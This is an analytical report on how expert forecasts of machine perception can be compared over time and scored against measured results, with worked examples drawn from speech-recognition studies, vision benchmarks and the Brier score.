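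The survey has no task specifically for touch. Among the tasks that probably need it, the predicted wait fell by 0.7 years for folding laundry and rose by 0.4 years for assembling LEGO sets, so both predicted dates moved slightly later. Neither change is distinguishable from chance.

Results from a single format can also differ from the combined results. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast for truck driving, which takes good eyesight, moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. But among respondents who answered in years, the predicted wait grew very slightly.

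### McKinsey's dates for sensory perception

McKinsey has published dates for "sensory perception", the catch-all capability that the OECD borrowed for its study of occupational tasks. A chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* compares 2017 and 2023 estimates of when technology would match the median person, and then the top quarter of people, at the tasks that businesses need workers to do.

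McKinsey's written description of the chart gives approximate years for eight of the 11 capabilities, and all eight moved earlier. The date for understanding natural language, for example, moved from around 2055 to around 2025. For sensory perception, the description gives no year for either edition, only "no change". A related capability, "social and emotional sensing", moved from around 2037 to around 2030. It includes recognising feelings, which a machine may do from a face or a voice, so evidence about the senses may be spread across both capabilities.

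"No change" could mean at least two things. McKinsey may have looked at machine perception again in 2023 and found that it was progressing as expected, which would make the remaining wait six years shorter. But the update was about generative AI, which at that time mainly produced text and images. McKinsey may have revised only the capabilities that generative AI seemed to affect and carried the others over from 2017, in which case the unchanged date contains no new information.

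The description doesn't show which of these happened. Its sources are McKinsey's occupation database and "McKinsey analysis". It refers to what "experts previously thought", but doesn't give the number of experts, the questions McKinsey asked them or how much they disagreed. McKinsey's 2023 estimate for the generation of new patterns and categories was around 2020, so it must be a judgement about the past. Without the individual answers, nobody outside the firm can repeat the comparison or test whether a difference is due to chance.

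McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and clients who expect rapid change are more likely to buy it. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) state in *Agents, robots, and us* that McKinsey's partners pay for its research institute's work and that no business or government commissions or funds it. That rules out pressure from a paying sponsor, but the partners earn their money from consulting. A commercial bias would presumably make the dates earlier, so it is a better reason to question the eight dates that moved than to question the date for sensory perception.

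The summary of the 2025 report doesn't update the date for sensory perception. Its main estimate is that existing technology, including technology shown only in a laboratory, could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. Software would account for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. Yee and colleagues add that most physical work still needs fine movement, dexterity and situational awareness that machines can't reliably match. This judgement is about whole activities in the present, so subtracting it from the 2017 or 2023 forecasts would be meaningless.

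### Following the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people since mid-2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It sends monthly surveys to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the opening wave. Panellists judged which level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, dividing their probability among the levels. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. They answered first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

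| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so the rise in their answers can't be due to a change in who took part. The question named the same calendar year in both waves, whereas "ten years away" would have meant a later date in the second wave.

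A panel also shows individual changes that averages hide. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two surveys of separate samples would have shown only a small overall rise, without these larger changes in both directions.

The choice of statistic affects how large the change looks. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level, but the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. A small change in an expert's estimate, such as raising the probability of an outcome from 45% to 51%, can change which outcome they consider most likely.

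People who stay on a panel may differ from those who leave, and after months of surveys they have probably thought more about forecasting than their colleagues have. The institute also publishes results between waves, so members can see what the rest of the panel thinks. Some may then move their answers towards the group's, as in a Delphi survey, without having learned anything about AI.

News can also arrive while a wave is still open. The 2026 wave ran from 20 April to 11 May and included forecasts of how long a software task AI would be able to complete. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a result for a new model that was about twice as good as the best one at the start of the wave. Only members who answered in the last three days could have taken this result into account.

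The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated question was about AI's effect on society, and its definition of human-level AI in the same wave covered only non-physical work. The update therefore provides no evidence about touch, smell or taste, and very little about sight and hearing. A similar panel for the senses could be small. Fifty specialists rating the same abilities every year would show changes in opinion more clearly than a new sample of fifty each year.

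### Checks before calling a difference a change of opinion

Suppose a 2022 survey put human-level smell at 2045 and a 2026 survey puts it at 2040. A reader or organiser can check several things before reporting that experts have become more optimistic.

- **Dates.** Both results should be calendar years. If respondents gave waits, a fall of four years between 2022 and 2026 is no change at all.
- **Wording.** The two questionnaires should match in their threshold, in whether a prototype counts and in the horizons they offer. The questions that come before the forecast matter too. Even a series as long as the Japanese Delphi surveys often rewords its topics.
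- **Analysis.** Someone should run the raw answers from both years through the same code. Published dates from different teams aren't comparable enough for a difference of a few years.
- **Respondents.** Suppose that sensor engineers expect 2050 and language researchers expect 2030. A survey with 30 engineers and 10 language researchers averages 2045, and one with 20 of each averages 2040. The forecast has moved by five years without anyone changing their mind. Comparing engineers with engineers reveals this.
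- **Chance.** The difference should be large compared with its own standard error. If the survey covers 20 abilities and only one has moved, chance is the likeliest reason.
- **Starting point.** If machines could already do the task in 2022, a later date in 2026 may only mean that respondents keep answering "now".

A difference that passes these checks may still arise because the experts have changed what they mean by "human level". To detect this, an organiser can describe the same imaginary device in every wave, such as one that identifies 50 common kitchen smells but fails when two are mixed, and ask how close it comes to a typical person. If the same experts rate it 4 out of 5 in 2022 and 3 in 2026, their standard has risen, and their forecasts for real machines probably show less progress than they have seen.

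## Checking forecasts against measured perception

Once a forecast's deadline has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what machines have done. A full check has five steps:

1. Fix the item exactly as the experts read it, including its threshold and deadline.
2. Find a test that fits the item.
3. Find out how people score on that test under the same conditions.
4. Find the date when a machine first reached the human score.
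5. Score the forecast.

Japan's panels never recorded when their topics came true, so their reviews stop before the last two steps. The human score is the easiest part to overlook, because researchers can rank machines without testing any people. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best speech recognisers now get about 4.4% of words wrong on a standard set of recordings, compared with 20 to 30% for the best systems of 2005. These figures don't show whether a person would do better on the same recordings.

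These percentages are word error rates, the usual measure of transcription:

> word error rate = (replaced words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If someone says "turn left at the old mill" and the machine writes "turn left at old bill now", it has replaced "mill" with "bill", missed "the" and added "now". It made three errors on six spoken words, so its word error rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.

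Borrowing a human score from another study is risky, because its recordings may have been easier or harder than the ones the AI was tested on. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found that two recognisers reached human-level accuracy when non-native speakers read aloud, but it took the human figure from earlier research. The result is plausible, but a direct comparison would need people to transcribe the same recordings.

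### The 2019 speech forecast

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is easier to check than most, because respondents were asked when somebody would have achieved a task and made the achievement public. One task was to transcribe speech as well as a typical person can, in various accents and in a noisy environment. Eleven respondents estimated the chance of this happening within one, five and ten years.

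| Deadline | Lowest answer | Mean | Median | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 years | 10% | 47% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 years | 40% | 74% | 80% | 100% |

Most people took the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, so their five-year deadline fell in autumn 2024. A technical error had removed questions from some questionnaires. The people affected answered a corrected version in March 2020, so their deadline was March 2025.

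Machines were far worse than people at recognising speech for decades. Lippmann (1997) found that they often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear, read speech, and did even worse in noise. By 2022, the gap on ordinary recordings had almost closed. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, professional transcribers had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. Professionals are harder to match than typical people, but these recordings did not test accents in noise.

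*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* is the closest match to the survey item. It compared four recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of people speaking a second language, and Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners. The task and threshold match those in the survey item, and the paper appeared early in 2024, several months before the deadline.

However, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) describes the same study more narrowly, reporting that Whisper matched people only when the speech was fairly loud compared with the noise.

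Other studies tested accents or noise separately. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compared Whisper with 75 people on English sentences spoken with US and Spanish accents. The Spanish accent increased errors by roughly similar amounts for both. Chen, Kwong and Creel (2024) published an earlier version of this comparison, *Accented sentence and word recognition*, in a journal supplement dated October 2024, right at the deadline.

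For noise, the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes an experiment by Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff. They played sentences to native British listeners and two speech recognisers, in steady noise or pub noise, with or without a face mask on the speaker. The newest version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Innovations Report's *Humans vs Machines* dates the publication to 12 November 2024, a month after most respondents had answered, although the model had been available since 2023.

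The strongest evidence that machines still hear worse than people comes from speech in rooms with echoes. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) used sentences from hearing tests to measure how loud speech must be, relative to noise, for a listener to get half the words right. For German speech in rooms with echoes, the largest Whisper model needed at least 5.9 decibels more than people did, which is about four times the power. It also performed like someone with mild hearing loss on unpredictable English sentences. But they estimated that the same model could beat people with normal hearing on US English in a room without echoes.

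Whisper probably achieved the task by early 2024 for English, with one person speaking at a time in moderate noise. The item described the setting only as "a noisy environment", which fits those conditions well enough. But a judge who imagined an echoing station hall would reasonably decide that no machine had achieved it by the deadline.

The date of the achievement is also uncertain, because Whisper became public in 2022 but the comparison with people on accented speech in noise came out in 2024. The wait was therefore between three and four and a half years. Another 19 respondents had answered in years instead of probabilities, and their median for a 50% chance was five years, close to the actual wait.

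### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

> Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Five-year speech forecast | Score if it came true in time | Score if it did not |
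|---|---|---|
| Mean, 47% | (0.47 − 1)² = 0.28 | (0.47 − 0)² = 0.22 |
| Median, 40% | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

If Whisper achieved the task, the researchers were a little too pessimistic, and both forecasts did slightly worse than a constant 50%. A forecast close to 50% can never score very well or very badly, so the dispute about echoes changes the score of the mean by only 0.06.

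Because the error is squared, researchers always get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a researcher believes that the chance is 40%. Answering 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Answering 60% to sound optimistic gives 0.28, and answering 0% to sound tough gives 0.40.

Scoring the group's mean also flatters the individuals. The 11 answers ranged from 10% to 80%, so if the task was achieved in time, individual scores range from 0.81 to 0.04. Their average can't be better than the score of the mean:

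> average of the individual scores = score of the mean + variance of the answers

Scoring forecasts against a single deadline can be unfair because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an event one week after the deadline counts as a complete miss, although the forecast was nearly right. Using all three deadlines reduces this problem. Assuming that no machine could do the task by autumn 2020, the mean forecasts score 0.02 for one year, 0.28 for five years and 0.07 for ten. The average is 0.12, much better than a constant 0.25, because the respondents correctly expected the wait to be longer than one year and shorter than ten.

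All three scores still depend on one event, and we can learn little from one event about how good the respondents are at forecasting. Four in ten events with a 40% chance should happen, so one that happened doesn't show that 40% was wrong. Judging forecasters takes many items. Zhang and colleagues made a start by counting how many milestones had come true by January 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 would have, with a range from 1 to 7, and two had. The 2019 forecasts implied about 1.7, with a range from 0 to 4, and one had. Both results fit the forecasts, but the ranges are so wide that almost any result would have fit.

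### Milestones for sight

The same survey had two items on recognising pictures: grouping unfamiliar objects, and recognising an object after seeing one labelled picture of it.

| Item | Five-year forecast (mean, median) | Score if it came true | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar objects | 66%, 80% | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.44, 0.64 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 33%, 28% | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.11, 0.08 |

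Judging whether a milestone has been met matters much more for these forecasts than it did for speech, and the judgements are less reliable. The best-known attempt is *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, in which Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI with the help of three judges. The table shows the milestones that depend on sight or hearing, with the survey's median dates for a 50% chance of reaching each one.

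| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | Achieved in 2021 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 2024 | 2027 | Not achieved |
| Build a 3D model from a video | 2026 | 2027 | Achieved in 2021, or not achieved |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2027 | Achieved in 2022, or not achieved |
| Provide phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not achieved |
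| Beat top StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not achieved |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not achieved |

The article contradicts itself on speech and 3D models. Its first table gives years for both, but its later tables mark them as not yet achieved, without explanation.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Alexander judged that machines could group unfamiliar objects in 2021, but Zhang and colleagues counted only the poker and Atari video game milestones as achieved by the end of that year. Alexander marked the Atari milestone as not achieved. Zhang and colleagues were reluctant to credit a machine with a task that nobody had specifically tested. They also did not count StarCraft, because the item required a machine to beat the very best players and DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached only the top 0.15% on the game's European server.

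If Alexander is right about grouping objects, the 2019 respondents did well, with a score of 0.12 for the mean and 0.04 for the median. The verdict on recognising an object seen once predates the 2024 deadline, so it can't settle that forecast. A fair test would also be hard to build. The survey's example was a platypus, but a system that has learned from millions of web pages has already seen plenty of them, as have many people. A tester would have to invent new objects, photograph each one in forests, kitchens and streets, and give one picture to the machine and one to each human participant. Until someone runs such a test, this forecast should stay unscored.

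### Hearing today

*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) is the clearest recent comparison of how well people and machines recognise speech in noise. Twenty people wrote down what they heard in recordings of about 11 seconds, which they could pause and replay. The noise ranged from slightly louder than the speech to much quieter. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate.

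| Listener | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |

In noise, the two best recognisers made less than half as many errors as people. Both were trained on huge collections of recordings that included noisy ones. The simpler QuartzNet nearly equalled people on clean speech but fell far behind them in noise, so a test on clean speech alone would have been a very poor guide to how well recognisers handle noise.

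An average can also hide rare but severe failures. Whisper sometimes repeats the same words over and over, and because added words count as errors, one such transcript had a word accuracy of −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted every negative result as zero so that a few of these failures would not dominate the average. That is sensible for comparing typical performance, but anyone who relies on a transcript would want to know how often such failures happen.

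Results are less favourable in other languages. Aldholmi tested Whisper and a commercial recogniser on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 20 listeners with typical sight and hearing got 60% of words right and Whisper got 55%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten blind listeners with normal hearing got 85%. Machines may therefore be close to typical Arabic listeners but far behind particularly good ones.

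These figures need some caution. Aldholmi reports an overall error rate of 45% for Whisper in the loudest noise, but only 25% for commands and 20% for questions, the only two kinds of sentence used. An overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts. The results for the other recogniser and the blind listeners show the same pattern, and it looks as if someone added the two rates instead of averaging them.

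Machines also do worse when the sound is damaged. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people did best overall on radio speech with missing or corrupted data. Whisper beat them only with one type of radio encoding and short gaps, and fell behind as the gaps grew. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern recognisers as comparable to people with anything from normal hearing to mild impairment. That range fits the evidence well, because results depend on the system, the language and the kind of noise.

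Following one voice among several is a separate ability, which O\*NET calls auditory attention. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that nine listeners repeated the right speaker's sentence 92% of the time when voices came from different places, while a large speech recogniser often mixed the speakers' words together or produced gibberish. The group of listeners was tiny. The study also found machine error rates above 80% in heavy noise, far worse than those of the best systems tested by de Oliveira and colleagues, so its results may reflect the limits of one recogniser more than those of machines in general. Still, software that has to write down everything it hears must be told which speaker to follow when two people talk at once.

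Evidence on locating sounds is weaker still. *SCENEBench* (2026) tested AI models that answer questions about recordings, and they averaged 3% accuracy on noise localisation in real clips. They seemed to focus on transcribing speech and to make little use of cues about movement. The result has no human score for comparison, and it concerns general-purpose models. A device that compares the arrival times of a sound at several microphones works differently, and could be excellent at finding the sound's direction without understanding speech. Anyone checking a forecast about sound localisation has to decide which kind of machine it covers.

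### Sight and depth today

In 2015, software passed the usually cited human score on ImageNet, an object recognition test that involves sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The test covers only part of sight, and in 2024 the OECD still placed machine vision at level 3 out of 5.

The choice of measure matters, as tests of finer visual judgements show. In *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of food to 8,382 people, who rated how good the taste, smell, texture and sound were likely to be. They then tested whether AI models could predict the average ratings from the photographs. Although the ratings cover other senses, this tests sight and knowledge about food.

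Most people expected most dishes to taste fairly good, with an average rating of about 3.9 on a scale converted to run from 1 to 5. The published variation between raters suggests that a model could answer 3.9 every time, without looking at the pictures, and typically miss a dish's average rating by only about half a point. Ishraq and colleagues found that low errors did hide poor judgement in this way. They recommend checking whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's, a test that a constant answer would fail.

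Individual people's ratings are unreliable too. One person's taste ratings had a reliability of only 0.17, where 1 would mean that everyone agreed, while the average of about 21 people had a reliability of 0.81. A machine that disagrees with one person about a picture may be no worse than another person, so a fair test has to compare it with a group's average and also measure how well individual people match that average.

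We can't check a forecast about depth perception without knowing which sensors it allows. Laser scanners measure distance far more precisely than any eye, so machines that use them have long been better than people at telling which of two parked cars is nearer. If the machine gets only one ordinary photograph, similar to the view of a person with one eye closed, the question is about perception. The test should then give people and machines the same photographs, including misleading ones, such as a toy car close to the camera with a real car far behind it.

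### Touch, smell and taste today

For touch, the nearest milestone in the surveys is folding laundry. In 2019, seventeen respondents gave a mean chance of 42% and a median of 50% that a robot would do this as well and as fast as a shop employee within five years. Alexander found that no robot had done so by 2023. If none had by autumn 2024 either, the scores are 0.18 for the mean and 0.25 for the median. But folding laundry also requires sight and dexterity, so this is weak evidence about touch.

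A better check on touch would not require skilled hands. A motor could draw the same pieces of fabric, at the same speed and pressure, across the fingertips of a robot and of blindfolded adults, who would each have to identify which two pieces match. This would test the perception of texture but not other parts of touch, such as noticing that a glass is starting to slip.

Names can mislead even more for smell and taste. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers six senses, including smell and taste, but every question is a written story. In one, a woman believes her cappuccino contains oat milk, then tastes almond in the foam, and the model has to work out whether she should change her mind. Three graduate students got 94% of such yes-or-no questions right, and the best model got 86%. The benchmark measures reasoning about what other people know, so a model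 could get every question right without being able to smell or taste anything.

This benchmark and the food photographs don't involve a chemical sensor, so they can't be used to check forecasts about machine smell or taste. A suitable test of smell would give a device and a group of people the same sealed jars on the same day, since smells fade. A test of taste would give them samples of the same food at the same temperature. People disagree about whether something tastes good, so the questions should have answers that a laboratory can confirm, such as which of two soups contains more salt.

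### IBM's forecast of 2012

Payne (2012), in *IBM predicts sensory technology for next 5 years*, reports that IBM devoted its annual list of five predictions to touch, sight, hearing, taste and smell. The predictions covered the next five years, so their deadline was December 2017. Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief innovation officer, said that new technologies "make it possible for machines to mimic and augment the senses".

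IBM's forecast can't be tested as a claim about human-level perception, because "mimic" sets no threshold. Meyerson's examples of machines that were beginning to sense things, self-parking cars and biometric security, already existed in 2012, so on a generous reading part of the forecast had come true before IBM made it.

A stricter reading is that machines would match a typical person in all five senses by the end of 2017. Hearing alone is enough to reject that, because machines probably did not match people on accented speech in noise until 2022 at the earliest, and even then only in some conditions. IBM gave no probabilities in the statement that Payne quotes. Treating each prediction as certain would give a Brier score of 0 for each sense matched in time and 1 for each sense that was not, so the average would be the share of predictions that failed. That scoring would probably be unfair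 to a company that wanted to describe promising research, which is a good reason not to use such lists as evidence of what experts expect.

### Two reviews with opposite conclusions

Alexander concluded that the experts in the 2016 survey had got the speed of progress "just right". He counted six milestones that they had forecast too early and six too late. By the dates in his table, however, six milestones came sooner than the median forecast and eight came later or were overdue, if half a year counts as late. Without speech and 3D models, on which the article contradicts itself, the counts are four and eight. None of these counts is uneven enough to show that the experts were generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

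Ten years after that survey, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and reached a very different conclusion, that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

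Both reviews can be right, partly because they cover different years. Alexander also graded the 2022 wave and found a pattern like Todd's. All nine milestones that the judges considered achieved came sooner than the median forecast, and eight came before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Respondents predicted future dates for several milestones that had been achieved before the survey.

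Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and keep choosing it. If a researcher says "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the machine arrives in 2022, the first forecast is correct and the second is six years too late. The median forecast date became three years later in the six years between the surveys, about half the shift that a constant wait would produce. Habits like this cause the largest errors when progress speeds up, as it did when Todd was checking the forecasts.

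An early review also misses some errors, because a forecast that is 30 years too late can't be shown to be wrong until a machine succeeds. In 2016, respondents predicted that AI would succeed in a leading mathematics competition for students in 2051 and produce proofs worthy of top journals in 2066. Machines had done neither when Alexander was writing, so these forecasts didn't count for or against the experts. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

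Neither review is mainly about the senses, and the misses on Alexander's list went in both directions. Machines wrote computer code sooner than the 2016 respondents expected, but phone banking, StarCraft and laundry, which all involve sight or hearing, were overdue. Moving every date earlier because of Todd's finding would have made the laundry forecast worse. The 2019 speech forecast slightly supports Todd's finding.

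### Do benchmarks overstate machine perception?

A common objection to checks like these is that machines do well on benchmarks but badly in ordinary life, and there is good evidence for it. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), the best recognisers, including a large version of Whisper, got about 38% of words wrong, compared with 2 to 3% on a standard test of clear, read English. In *CARB* (2026), error rates were roughly twice as high for heavily accented speakers as for native speakers, and single-word answers were the hardest, with 34 to 68% of words wrong.

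The best reply is that people find these recordings harder too. A fall from 97% to 62% shows that the machine has trouble with the accent, but not that a typical person would have less trouble. Neither of those error rates comes with a human error rate for comparison. When people and Whisper transcribed the same Spanish-accented sentences, both made more mistakes, and the increases were roughly similar. On de Oliveira and colleagues' noisy recordings, the two best recognisers had a larger lead over people than on clean speech, although QuartzNet and wav2vec2 fell well behind.

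Besides accent, the two sets of recordings in the Nepali comparison differ in their speakers, texts and microphones, and perhaps in how carefully someone prepared the correct transcripts. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which compares successive recognisers on minority accents, handles this better by including mainstream US English in every dataset as a control. If a recogniser also struggles with the control, the recordings are probably the cause. Even with this control, the paper describes the gaps between standard and minority accents as enduring.

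Artificial tests can make machines look better or worse than real recordings do. *SCENEBench* used both computer-made and real recordings. On the real ones, models were worse at locating noises (3% accuracy versus 10%) but much better at identifying background sounds (45% versus 14%). One reason for the better result is that in many real clips the background sound didn't cover the speech the whole time. Whether a benchmark overstates an ability therefore depends on the details of the test, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for it.

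The objection is more convincing when it is about the kind of mistake. The University of Zurich reports that people who couldn't make out a sentence tended to write down fragments, while Whisper tended to complete it incorrectly. Word error rates count a missing word and a wrong one equally. In a doctor's notes, a gap that makes someone check the recording is much safer than a fluent sentence naming the wrong drug. A machine that meets a forecast's threshold by matching a typical person's error rate can still be worse at that job, unless the threshold also limits how many of its errors may look like correct sentences.
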